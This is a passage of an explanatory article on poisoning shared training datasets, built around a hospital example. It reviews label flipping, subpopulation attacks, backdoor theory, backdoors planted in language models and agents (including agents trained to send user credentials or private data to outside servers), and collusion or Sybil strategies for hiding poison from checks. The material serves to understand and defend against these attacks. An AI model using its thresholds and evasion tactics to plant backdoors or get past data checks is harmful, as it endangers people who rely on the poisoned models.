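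With 100 honest records per poisoned one, the threshold is about 1.7 million parameters. With the hospital's nine honest records per poisoned one, the formula gives 13,689, but the theorem doesn't apply to a dataset this small. It requires at least 1,024 parameters and, for d parameters, at least 6,272 d ln d honest records, so the minimum is about 44 million records. A variant for smaller datasets would need about 257,000 poisoned records in the hospital's case. The inputs must also vary equally in every direction, but real measurements such as age and blood pressure tend to rise together.

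Hoang's experiments support the general trend. As the number of parameters grew, error under attack first fell and then rose. In one test, two poisoned inputs among 5,002 badly damaged a linear regression that used a robust average. But the attacker injected gradients during training, which a contributor can't do. For neural networks, Hoang offers only an informal argument. The hospital has some reason to leave out measurements that add little, but it has no reliable figure for how many parameters are too many.

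### Label flipping and backdoors compared

Khan and Abusaqer compared random label flipping with a backdoor on logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees. They trained the models on 8,000 images and tested them on 2,000, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Cells with three numbers give results at poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. Losses are in percentage points, and a negative loss means accuracy rose.

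| Dataset and model | Accuracy without poison | Accuracy lost to flips | Clean accuracy lost to backdoor | Backdoor attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 / 4.15 / 7.05 | −0.05 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 98.6% / 98.9% / 98.8% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 2.75 / 3.55 / 4.95 | 0.70 / −0.15 / 1.15 | 99.6% / 99.6% / 99.6% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 / 0.35 / 0.75 | −0.05 / 0.30 / 0.50 | 100% / 100% / 100% |
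| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 / 3.20 / 5.00 | 0.65 / 0.45 / 0.95 | 96.7% / 98.8% / 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 5.15 / 6.60 / 6.00 | 0.50 / 0.25 / 3.30 | 99.3% / 99.5% / 99.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 / 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.00 / 0.70 / 0.10 | 99.2% / 100% / 100% |

Random label flips lowered the linear models' accuracy by 1.9 to 7.05 points. The random forest was the most accurate model and the least affected by the flips, never losing more than 0.75 points. The backdoor worked on at least 96.7% of triggered images in every case, including on the random forest, and usually caused little loss of clean accuracy.

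Small differences in the table mean little, because each result comes from a single random seed and chance alone can move an accuracy measured on 2,000 images by about a point. Chance may be why the linear SVM lost more accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with 10% of labels flipped than with 20%. The researchers trained on one pooled dataset, so the results should carry over to the hospital. But they tested no neural networks, and they flipped labels at random, so the forest's results don't show that it would withstand carefully chosen flips.

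### What the hospital would notice

A reference set is best at revealing a general loss of accuracy, because every record helps to measure it. If the hospital's model should be 90% accurate, its accuracy on the 500 reference records will typically vary by about 1.3 points by chance. A 7-point drop would stand out, but a 2-point drop might not. The hospital has no unpoisoned model for comparison, but an older model or published results on similar patients could give it a rough idea of what accuracy to expect. Once the hospital notices the problem, it can look for the bad dataset and retrain, so an attacker who wants lasting damage has a reason to keep the damage small or confined to certain cases.

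In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) tested attacks aimed at a single group within the data. The attacker could only add records to the training set and never saw it, but had a separate sample of similar data, as an insider at the hospital might. The attacker picked a cluster of similar images from that sample and added some of them to the training set with a wrong label. On CIFAR-10, adding 126 records, about 0.5% of the training set, produced a 74% error rate in one group, while accuracy on other images stayed about the same.

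Such results come from the most vulnerable groups. In the Adult dataset, Jagielski and colleagues defined groups by education, race and gender, and added one poisoned record for every honest record in the group. Error rose by 46.7 percentage points in the worst-affected group, but by an average of 14.8 points across the ten worst-affected groups.

Larger neural networks can be more vulnerable to poisoning that targets one group in the data. In *Fragile Giants* (2024), Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues ran 1,626 experiments in which they flipped labels within one group. With two poisoned records for every clean one in the group, the largest models lost 89% more accuracy on the attacked group than the smallest models on Adult, 45% more on online comments and 22% more on photographs of faces. In one group of 314 comments, accuracy fell by 2 points in the smallest language model and by 82 points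 in a larger one. Accuracy on the smallest groups barely changed in any model, possibly because the models didn't generalise the wrong labels to the rest of the group. Gupta and colleagues also report that *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found no link between group size and vulnerability in linear models, so the recipient can't use size alone to decide which groups are safe.

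Suppose patients over eighty make up 2% of the hospital's data, or about 360 honest records. An insider could add an equal number of poisoned records, which would be less than 2% of the merged set. If the model's error on these patients rose from 10% to 60%, its overall accuracy would fall by one percentage point, which is within the normal variation on 500 records.

The reference set would contain about ten patients over eighty, and six wrong answers among them would look suspicious if the hospital checked that group separately. A smaller effect would be harder to spot, because if the hospital checked 50 groups of ten patients each, there would be a 47% chance of finding four or more errors in at least one group even if the model's true error rate were 10% in all of them. An attacker may also use clustering to find a group of patients who share no recorded trait, so the hospital wouldn't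 know to check them. And if the group makes up only 0.2% of patients, a random reference set of 500 has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

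## How a poisoned dataset plants hidden behaviour

An attacker who targets a small group of patients risks a few of them appearing in the hospital's reference set. A backdoor avoids that risk as long as none of the hospital's checked records contains the trigger.

### How training picks up a trigger

Suppose every patient record has a referral code, and no honest record uses the code X99. An insider takes 100 records of ill patients, enters X99 in each and labels them "healthy". The hospital merges them with the other 19,900 records and trains a logistic regression, which turns a weighted total z into a probability of illness:

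P(ill) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), with z = w·x + vτ.

Here x stands for the ordinary measurements and w for their weights. The number τ is 1 if the record has the code X99 and 0 otherwise, and v is the weight on that code. For one record, the gradient of the loss with respect to v is

(P(ill) − y) τ,

where y is 1 if the label is "ill" and 0 if it is "healthy".

The 19,900 honest records all have τ = 0, so they have no effect on v. The 100 poisoned records have τ = 1 and y = 0, so they all push v down. Without the code X99, an ill patient whose measurements add up to 3 has a predicted probability of illness of 95%, whatever the value of v. Once v reaches −6, adding the code lowers the patient's total to −3 and the probability to 5%.

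The poisoned records also change w at first, since they describe ill patients with the wrong label. But as v falls, the model fits these records better and their gradient shrinks, so w ends up close to the value it would have reached with only the honest records. Clean accuracy therefore hardly changes. If the insider had mislabelled the same patients without adding a code, training could have fitted them only by changing w, which affects the predictions for every patient.

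A neural network that processes images has no separate input feature for the trigger, so the network has to learn to detect it. Learning to do this reduces the training loss because the trigger perfectly predicts the attacker's label in the poisoned images.

### When a model has room for a hidden rule

The code X99 works as a trigger because the model can give it any weight without making a mistake on a clean record. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) generalises this idea by defining memorization capacity as the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a type of model can label in any way while still labelling real inputs correctly with probability 1.

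They then prove that a backdoor exists if this capacity is at least one, counting only sets of inputs that a permitted trigger can produce, and that no attack can meet their conditions for success if it is zero. A capacity of k lets an attacker plant k backdoors with k different triggers, a result that also appears in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025).

For a linear model with d inputs, the capacity is at least d − s if the honest records vary in only s directions. An unused code leaves one direction free. A table that lists each patient's weight in both kilograms and pounds also leaves one free, though less obviously. The two columns always agree in honest records, so those records don't constrain how a linear model responds when the columns disagree. An attacker could use a mismatch as the trigger, and the hospital could prevent this by deleting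 one of the columns.

By contrast, a linear model has zero capacity if honest records cover every combination of measurements in a convex region (one without dents or holes) and the trigger must stay inside that region. Any linear rule that differs from the true one would then misclassify some real patients.

A more flexible model can have capacity for hidden triggers even when clean data cover every possible input. Manoj and Blum give the example of a single measurement between 0 and 1, where the correct answer changes s times over that range and the model's answer can change up to d times. The capacity is then at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. If the correct answer changes at one cutoff and the model allows five changes, an attacker can plant at least two triggers, such as two exact readings that practically no patient has.

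The theory also says how many poisoned records are enough. It is of the order of

(VC + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. VC stands for the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of how many different labellings a type of model can produce. The number of honest records doesn't appear in this expression, so the poisoned records can be a tiny share of the merged set.

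The formula leaves out a constant factor, so the hospital can't use it to calculate a safe number. The theory also assumes that some model in the class fits all the honest data perfectly, which is rarely true of medical records. A zero capacity rules out only a backdoor that doesn't reduce clean accuracy, so an attacker who accepts some mistakes on ordinary patients may still partly succeed.

### A contributor who supplies only one class

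Some contributors have examples of only one class. A specialist clinic might send the hospital data from ill patients only, and each person in a face-recognition dataset might supply only their own photographs. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues, 2024) studied how much an attacker in this position can do. The attacker adds a trigger to some images of one class and leaves the labels correct, without seeing the other classes or knowing the victim's architecture or training procedure.

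An attacker in this position can cause errors in only one direction without changing labels. By adding a trigger to the records of correctly labelled ill patients, the clinic could teach the model to classify healthy patients as ill when their records contain the trigger. Teaching it to classify ill patients as healthy would require relabelling records, which a doctor might notice.

Correct labels also make the backdoor harder to learn. If the clinic adds a trigger to a typical ill patient's record, the model can predict the label from the symptoms, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. Nguyen and colleagues therefore had the attacker choose images that look least like the rest of their class. Ordinary features predict the label poorly for these images, so the trigger is more useful for predicting it. The attacker had no data from the other classes, so it found these images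 by using a ready-made image model to measure how far each image was from its nearest neighbours in the class.

They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes have 5,000 training images each, and on GTSRB, a collection of 39,209 traffic-sign images. The table gives attack success rates for one neural network, ResNet18, when the attacker poisoned 5%, 10% and 20% of the class. On CIFAR-10, those amounts are 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the merged set.

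| Dataset and trigger | Images chosen at random | Unusual images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, checkerboard patch | 31% / 45% / 78% | 86% / 92% / 99% |
| CIFAR-10, faint overlaid picture | 29% / 38% / 44% | 45% / 53% / 66% |
| CIFAR-10, wave pattern | 50% / 61% / 78% | 76% / 81% / 86% |
| Traffic signs, checkerboard patch | 6% / 6% / 6% | 10% / 11% / 18% |
| Traffic signs, faint overlaid picture | 36% / 42% / 49% | 39% / 48% / 51% |
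| Traffic signs, wave pattern | 48% / 48% / 49% | 55% / 57% / 59% |

Choosing unusual images helped in every case, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 94.5%. But the patch that succeeded on 86% to 99% of CIFAR-10 images mostly failed on traffic signs, so an attacker can't assume that a method that worked on one dataset will work on another.

The attack's success rate also depended on the victim's architecture. With 500 unusual CIFAR-10 images and the checkerboard patch, it was 92% on ResNet18, 83% on the older VGG19 and 47% on a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a series of small pieces.

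A contributor can plant the hidden behaviour by supplying only part of a class. When Nguyen and colleagues gave the attacker a fifth of the CIFAR-10 class, the wave-pattern attack succeeded on 69% of images, compared with 76% when the attacker had the whole class. Getting data on ill patients from several suppliers would therefore give the hospital little protection from this attack.

A better trigger can reduce the number of records the attacker needs. Narcissus, an attack that optimises the trigger, had a success rate of 56% when 25 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, or 0.05% of the training set. The rate was 90% with 25 unusual images and 13% with 25 typical ones.

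In the face-recognition test, the attack needed far more poisoned images. The attacked person had 322 training photographs, and poisoning half of them gave a success rate of 62%, even with unusual photographs. Poisoning a fifth gave a rate of 25%.

### Tying an ordinary attribute to a label

The trigger in Hayes and Ohrimenko's contamination attack occurs naturally, so nobody needs to alter inputs after training. In their example, a malicious bank contributes data to a shared model for mortgage decisions and uses that data to tie an attribute such as gender or race to rejection. Other banks that use the model then reject more applicants with that attribute, who may become the malicious bank's customers.

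The attacker decides how many records to alter, based on how many might attract attention, and gives each one the chosen attribute and label. The algorithm starts with records that already have that label, changing only their attributes, and relabels others if there are too few. The rest of the attacker's dataset stays genuine and useful.

Hayes and Ohrimenko tested the attack on three datasets, each divided among ten parties, with at most one of them malicious:

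- Adult, the census data, which they used to predict a person's education level in four classes. The attacker tied the race attribute "Black" to low education.
- Credit Card, where the model predicts whether a customer will default. The attacker tied being a single man to default.
- News20, a collection of newsgroup posts on 20 topics, with about 1,075 training posts per party. The attacker tied the word "Computer", or in another test "BMW", to the topic of baseball.

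The central server trained neural networks on the pooled records, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 runs with different random splits.

Their measure, contamination accuracy, is the share of records with the chosen attribute to which the model gives the attacker's label. If A is the set of test records with the attribute, c is the attacker's label and f is the trained model, it equals

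|{x in A : f(x) = c}| / |A|.

The next table gives the attack success rate on ordinary records, rather than triggered ones, for clean training data and for training data in which 5% of records were contaminated.

| Dataset | Attribute and label | No contamination | 5% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Black, low education | 0% | 22% |
| Credit Card | Single man, default | 11% | 23% |
| News20 | "Computer", baseball | 0% | 37% |
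| News20 | "BMW", baseball | 0% | 38% |

One party can alter 5% of the merged set by changing half of its own records, so a contributor to the hospital's model would need to change 1,000 of their 2,000. These results, like others from pooled training, should apply well to the hospital.

Even with contamination, the pooled model had higher validation accuracy than a model trained on one honest party's data, although the gap narrowed as the attacker altered more records. The contaminated models therefore passed the server's test for release. If the hospital compared the merged model with one trained only on its own records, it could well find the merged model better overall, even though that model would be worse for patients with the chosen attribute.

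At 5% contamination, the attack changed only a minority of predictions, while many trigger backdoors work almost every time. The attack is probably weaker because clean records also contain the attribute, and most of them contradict the attacker's rule. It more easily changes predictions for people whose other attributes already put them close to the attacker's label.

### Language models and agents

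A recipient might also use shared datasets to fine-tune a language model, a text-generating model that has usually already been trained on a huge collection of documents. The best-known evidence on how much poisoned data it takes to plant hidden behaviour in language models comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Most of its experiments concern pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

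The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so larger models got more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by random tokens. They trained every combination of model size and number of poisoned documents with three random seeds. A successful backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

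The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models were also about equally vulnerable when Souly and colleagues halved or doubled their clean text, so the result doesn't depend on larger models being easier to poison.

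Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the recipient's situation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of harmless instructions, harmful requests that the model should refuse, and poisoned records that showed it complying with a harmful request after a trigger. For a given number of poisoned records, increasing the number of harmless instructions from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

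In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied agents, which are language models that take actions such as running a search or changing an order. Developers train them on traces, which are records of what an agent saw and did at each step. In one scenario, the attacker is a data provider who mixes poisoned traces into a dataset. In these traces, the agent sends private user information to an outside server when a trigger appears.

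The researchers added poisoned traces to 4,000 clean ones used to train an agent that handles shop customers' requests. The attack succeeded 0% of the time with 40 poisoned traces, 1.02% with 80, and 97.13% with 100. For a web-browsing agent trained on about 45,000 examples, the attack needed at least 225 poisoned examples to have any effect, and it succeeded 99.1% of the time with 454. In both settings, the poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data.

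The number of records an attacker needs also depends on the trigger. When poisoned examples made up 5% of the web data, a trigger that looked like ordinary webpage text worked 98.2% of the time, but a random string of the same length worked only 8.4% of the time. Raising the share to 25% increased the random string's success rate to 59.0% but cut the agent's success on ordinary tasks by nearly half.

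In a third experiment, described in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned two language models to classify computer-security alerts as benign or malicious. They added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labelled "benign", to 1,000 correctly labelled alerts. The resulting models dismissed every malicious alert from Alice in the test set. Because the trigger was the user name, an insider with that name could set off the backdoor just by logging in.

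However, this experiment is weak evidence of a hidden rule about Alice. Both poisoned models scored exactly 82.7% on the ordinary test alerts. One of them, Qwen3, had scored 17.3% before any fine-tuning and called none of Alice's alerts benign. If it was calling every alert malicious, then 17.3% of the test alerts were malicious, and a model that called every alert benign would score 82.7%. The poisoned models may therefore have called every alert benign, not just Alice's. Results on malicious alerts from other users would settle the question, but Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report them. Even after clean fine-tuning, Qwen3 missed 71% of Alice's malicious alerts. The alerts were also synthetic and very simple.

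### Do honest contributors dilute the poison?

The hospital might hope that more honest data would drown out a backdoor. Whether it does depends largely on how many honest records contain the attacker's pattern. Suppose k poisoned records and n honest ones contain it, and a share p of those honest records already have the attacker's label. Among all records with the pattern, the share with that label is

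(k + pn) / (k + n).

No honest record contains the code X99, so n = 0 and the share stays at 100% however many honest records the hospital adds. More honest data help when the attacker uses an ordinary attribute such as smoking. If an insider's 1,000 records all show smokers labelled "ill", and the 19,000 honest records include 3,800 smokers, 10% of them ill, then 29% of smokers in the merged set have the label "ill". Doubling the honest data lowers this to 20%.

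Even a share of 100% isn't enough if the model sees too few examples to learn the pattern. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested separately how the number of poisoned examples and their share affect whether the model learns it. Their backdoor makes an agent upload the user's credentials once the system date reaches 2026. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 benign ones, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time.

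No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when they made up nearly half the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, but showed no steady trend with their share of the data. The attacker in this paper also trains the model, which a contributor can't do, but these runs varied only the data and the random seed. A contributor's poisoned records should therefore have much the same effect if the recipient trains with similar settings.

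Near the threshold, four random seeds gave success rates from 23% to 99.7% with the same numbers of poisoned and benign examples. The jump from 1.02% to 97.13% that Boisvert and colleagues saw between 80 and 100 traces may therefore be partly luck, and a recipient can't assume that 80 traces are safe.

The share of poisoned examples did affect how well hidden the backdoor was. When poisoned examples didn't outnumber benign ones, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor misbehaved on at most 2% of inputs without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, only 7 of 27 misbehaved that rarely. A model needs examples without the trigger to learn that the behaviour depends on it, and on a sharing platform honest contributors supply these examples. Their data may therefore help hide the backdoor, even though it can't dilute it.

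Some experiments that vary the poisoned share of a dataset also change the number of poisoned records, so they can't separate the two effects. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), raising the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 10% increased the attack's success rate on a hate-speech dataset from 0% to 60%. The dataset stayed the same size, so the number of poisoned records also rose twentyfold. In a test by Nguyen and colleagues, the attacker poisoned 10% of one traffic-sign class, and the success rate was 57% for a class of 1,500 images and 28% for one of 150. That fits the view that the number of poisoned records matters, but the smaller class also made up less of the merged set, and some signs may be easier to attack.

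Even when honest records lack the trigger, the number of poisoned records an attacker needs depends on how the recipient trains the model. Souly and colleagues found that the attacker needs more if the recipient uses a lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, or if many poisoned records fall in the same batch. They suspect that the model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data, and a crowded batch uses up many records in one step.

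The order of the records also matters. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned on the poisoned records first and then on clean ones, the backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean records. But when Boisvert and colleagues continued training poisoned shop agents on up to 5,000 clean examples, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because half of those agents' original training data was poisoned and their clean training was far shorter. A hospital that shuffles all its datasets together wouldn't get this benefit from clean records, because poisoned ones would keep appearing until training ended.

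If honest records don't contain the trigger, the hospital would therefore benefit more from limiting how many records it takes from each contributor than from recruiting more contributors. But a limit of 2,000 records would be too high, because one contributor could still supply the 250 documents, 100 shop traces or 1,000 agent examples that were enough in these experiments.

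## What colluding attackers gain

If the hospital accepts fewer records from each contributor, an attacker can respond by finding partners or opening more accounts. Collusion between attackers can get more poisoned records into the training set and make them harder to spot. It doesn't make a given set of poisoned records more harmful, because an ordinary training program doesn't use information about who sent them.

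If the hospital merges its ten datasets, discards the contributors' names and shuffles the records, the model f = T(D) depends only on the merged set D, apart from chance effects such as record order. A thousand poisoned records then do the same damage whether one contributor sent them all or five sent 200 each. Experiments with a single attacker, such as the contamination experiments on pooled data, are therefore a fair guide to what colluding attackers could do when the same fraction of the merged set is poisoned.

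Which clinic sent a record can matter if the hospital keeps some trace of the source. A column naming the source clinic would let the model treat each clinic's patients differently. A cleaning program that runs on each dataset separately may also delete records from a heavily poisoned dataset that it would have kept in a lightly poisoned one.

### Splitting poison across accounts

In the earlier example, attackers could put all 1,000 poisoned records of smokers labelled "ill" in one dataset, or 200 in each of five, in place of honest records. An honest dataset of 2,000 patients includes 400 smokers, 40 of them ill.

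| | One attacker | Five attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share of each attacker's dataset | 50% | 10% |
| Smokers in each attacker's dataset | 60% | 28% |
| Share of those smokers labelled "ill" | 85% | 42% |
| Poisoned share of the merged set | 5% | 5% |
| Share of all smokers labelled "ill" | 29% | 29% |

The hospital would train essentially the same model in both cases. But a dataset in which 60% of patients smoke looks odd beside nine in which 20% do, while a clinic might have a rate of 28% just because it serves an industrial town.

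Splitting helps much less against someone who reads individual records. Suppose a doctor reads 50 records from each of the ten datasets and recognises one in ten of the poisoned ones. Whether or not the poison is split, the doctor will read about 25 poisoned records and have about a 92% chance of catching at least one.

Splitting the poisoned records across five datasets also helps the attackers after the hospital discovers a bad record. Dropping the dataset that contained it removes all 1,000 poisoned records if they were in one dataset, but only 200 if they were split. To remove the rest, the hospital has to work out which other contributors were involved. Dropping all five datasets would remove half its training data, including 9,000 honest records.

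Splitting the poison across several accounts also changes the odds that any of it arrives. If the hospital has a 30% chance of downloading each dataset, independently of the others, a lone attacker has a 30% chance of delivering all 1,000 records. Five attackers with 200 records each have an 83% chance of delivering at least 200 and a 47% chance of delivering at least 400, but only a 0.2% chance of delivering all 1,000. Splitting therefore helps when a backdoor needs a few hundred records, but hurts when an attack needs every record.

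Collusion also increases the number of poisoned records attackers can supply. If each contributor can supply 2,000 records, one attacker controls at most 10% of the merged set and two control at most 20%. The Kearns and Li limit rises from 11% to 25%, because the second attacker adds malicious records and also replaces an honest contributor. In pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Under a stricter cap of 100 records each, three colluding contributors could supply that many, but one could not.

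One person with several accounts can do all of this alone, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. That person doesn't have to recruit anyone or worry that a partner will talk, but does need several convincing datasets. In the smoking example, an attacker with five accounts needs 9,000 honest-looking records around the poison, compared with 1,000 for a single account. Copying those records from other contributors would leave duplicates that the hospital could find. The difficulty also depends on how strictly the platform limits accounts.

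### False agreement between datasets

The hospital may compare its contributors' datasets, assuming that most contributors are honest. With one attacker, nine datasets show illness in 10% of smokers and one shows it in 85%, so it's clear which dataset to investigate. With five attackers, five datasets show 10% and five show 42%. The hospital can see that the contributors disagree, but it can't tell from the data alone which group is right.

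A rule that takes the median of the ten rates gives 10% with one attacker and 26% with five. A sixth attacker with similar data would raise the median to 42%. Voting defences, which combine models trained on separate parts of the data, can fail similarly once attackers control enough votes.

The hospital should be able to resolve the disagreement about smoking with its 500 reference records. They include around 100 smokers, of whom about ten are ill, and so few would almost never be ill if the true rate were 42%. The hospital can't use the records to check the referral code X99, because none of the patients in them has it. It might take the code for a typing error and delete it if only one dataset contains it, but when five do, X99 looks like a code that clinics really use.

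Colluding attackers can also make their datasets match in harmless ways. For example, they could all use the same unusual mix of ages so that a poisoned dataset no longer stands out for its ages. These tactics change which records the hospital lets through, but not how a given record affects training.

### How much k of m contributors can achieve

*Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) studies how much damage a group of contributors can do to any learning process, even if each stays close to honest behaviour. In its (k,p)-poisoning model, an attacker picks k of the m contributors at the start and controls part of what they send. A corrupted contributor's data must stay within statistical distance p of honest data, which is no restriction when p = 1. Statistical distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two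 sources of data assign to the same event. For example, a contributor who replaces each record with probability p and leaves the rest honest stays within the limit.

The attack can provably do damage on the order of p·k/m, roughly the share of the merged data that the attacker controls. If one of the hospital's ten contributors poisons half their records, p·k/m is 0.5 × 1/10 = 0.05. If five contributors each poison a tenth of their records, it is 0.1 × 5/10 = 0.05. The guarantee is therefore the same however the attackers split the poison, as the merging argument suggests.

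The proof builds on an older result by Ben-Or and Linial about groups that jointly toss a coin. Let q be the probability that honest contributors would produce some bad outcome by chance, such as a model that misdiagnoses more than 15% of patients over eighty. If an attacker fully controls k of the m contributors, and picks them well, the probability of the bad outcome can rise to at least

q^(1 − k/m).

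With q = 0.1 and k/m = 0.2, this is 0.1^0.8, or about 0.16, so two of the hospital's ten contributors could raise a 10% risk to about 16%.

An extreme case shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose the model turns out badly only if all ten datasets are unlucky samples, and each has a 79.4% chance of being unlucky. The chance of all ten being unlucky is 0.794¹⁰, or about 10%. Two attackers can choose unlucky datasets on purpose, which leaves only eight to chance and raises the probability to 0.794⁸, or about 16%. Attackers can't do better in this case, so no stronger guarantee could hold for every learning process. In other cases they can do far better. If the outcome depended on a single dataset and an attacker supplied it, the probability could rise to 100%.

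For attackers with only partial control, the conference version, *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, gives the bound q^(1 − p·k/m). The hospital's attackers with p·k/m = 0.05 could raise a 10% risk to about 11.2%. The 2018 version also gives a simpler bound for errors on a chosen patient, q + (p·k/m)(1 − q), ignoring a small error term. That formula can't be right in general, because it gives 28% for two fully controlled contributors, which is impossible in the example with ten unlucky datasets, and it implies that attackers can cause errors even when no possible set of honest data would lead to one.

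The attack in the proof works by trial and error. When a corrupted contributor's turn comes, the attacker draws a plausible contribution, simulates what the remaining contributors might send, and trains a model on the result. The attacker repeats this until a simulated model has the bad property, then submits the contribution that produced it. With q = 0.1, the first corrupted contributor would need about ten simulated trainings on average, which takes little compute for a logistic regression but a lot for a large neural network.

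An honest person could have sent each contribution in this attack, so if honest labels are always correct, a doctor checking the records would find no false ones. However, such an attack can't produce an outcome that honest data would never produce. For example, if no honest record contains the code X99 and honest training never yields a model that responds to it as the attacker wants, then q = 0, and the bound stays at zero for any number of attackers. The theorem therefore concerns bad outcomes that honest data could produce by chance and that attackers can make more likely. It has little bearing on backdoors with made-up triggers, which use records that honest contributors would never send.

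The theorem also assumes that contributions arrive in sequence and that the attacker sees all the earlier ones. On an open platform, attackers who upload last nearly meet this assumption, though they don't know which datasets the hospital will choose. Attackers who upload first and never update their data can't adapt to other contributions. Colluding attackers could arrange for the partner with the strongest poison to upload last.

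The attacker must also be able to simulate the hospital's training. The bounds on bad outcomes and on a chosen patient require training that is deterministic, or whose randomness the attacker can learn. A third result, on average error, holds when the training is random. It guarantees that the attacker can raise the average error by at least (p·k/2m)·ν, again minus a small error term, where ν is the variance of the model's error rate across honest runs. If that error rate typically varies by one percentage point, then ν = 0.0001, and the guaranteed increase from two fully controlled contributors is only 0.001 percentage points. The actual increase could be much larger, since this is only a lower bound.

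### Attackers who have never met

Several attackers may poison the same training set without knowing about one another. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) tested whether the backdoors of several attackers would interfere with one another. The attackers controlled only part of the data, while the victim controlled the training and had a small set of trusted examples.

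The researchers put seven backdoors into CIFAR-10 at once and six into GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. The triggers included a small patch, a single changed pixel, faint overlaid patterns and wave-like stripes. In total, they poisoned about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images and 10% of the traffic signs. The models learned all the backdoors fairly well, and clean accuracy fell only slightly.

One backdoor even worked better when others were present. The single-pixel trigger succeeded on just 1% of images when it was the only trigger in the traffic-sign data, but on more than 90% when the other five were there too. Alex and colleagues suspect that the patch trigger, which sat in the same corner of the image, made the network more sensitive to that corner. They didn't test this explanation separately. If it's right, an attacker could benefit from another attacker's poison without any agreement between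 them.

Simultaneous attacks can also defeat defences that can handle each attack on its own. Neural Cleanse, a method that searches each class for an unusually small trigger, stopped four of the six traffic-sign backdoors almost completely when each was the only one present. If many classes have backdoors, small triggers are no longer unusual, and the method may fail to detect any of the backdoors. Across the existing defences that Alex and colleagues tried against simultaneous attacks, the attack success rate averaged 64% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on the traffic signs.

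The experiment did not test some of the ways uncoordinated attackers could interfere with one another. The researchers gave every backdoor a different target label and never put two triggers in the same image, but attackers who don't coordinate can't ensure either condition. If two of the hospital's contributors both chose X99, and one labelled their 100 records "healthy" while the other labelled 100 similar records "ill", the model would learn that the code is a poor predictor of illness, and both attacks would probably fail. Such collisions should be rare because there are many possible codes, but they are more likely between attackers who exploit common attributes such as age or smoking.

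Attackers gain most from coordinating when each has too few records to succeed alone. When Boisvert and colleagues poisoned shop agents, 80 traces had almost no effect and 100 worked nearly every time, although that jump may have been partly luck. Four contributors with 25 traces each would have 100 between them if they agreed on a trigger and a behaviour. If each picked their own, the four separate 25-trace attempts would probably all fail.

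### Groups of users who coordinate openly

Some groups alter their data without trying to keep it secret. Customers might want to change how a company's model rates a product, or workers might object to how a platform ranks them. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) shows how such a group can choose its strategy and predict its chance of success before anyone takes a risk. In its setup, each member has one record, and the group agrees on a rule for changing the records.

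Research on colluding attackers has studied three goals. In signal planting, the group ties a set of characteristics to a chosen label, much as a backdoor does. In signal unplanting, it tries to stop the model from giving a certain label to records with those characteristics. In signal erasing, it tries to make some characteristics irrelevant to the prediction.

Planting requires no research, since members can submit as many records as possible with the chosen characteristics and label. For unplanting, they need to know which other label would be easiest to promote. If records of a certain kind are usually labelled "excellent" and the next most common label is "good", the group needs to alter fewer records to make "good" the most common label than to do the same for "poor". Members can estimate these frequencies by pooling their records, which a single user with one record can't do.

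Pooling records could help the hospital's attackers estimate shares more accurately. By the formula Gauthier and colleagues use for estimation error, a share estimated from k records is, with 95% confidence, too high by no more than √(log(20)/2k). That limit is 2.7 percentage points for one contributor with 2,000 records and 1.2 points for five contributors with 10,000 between them. The gain matters mainly if contributors can't see one another's data, because on an open platform one attacker can download all ten datasets and make the better estimate alone.

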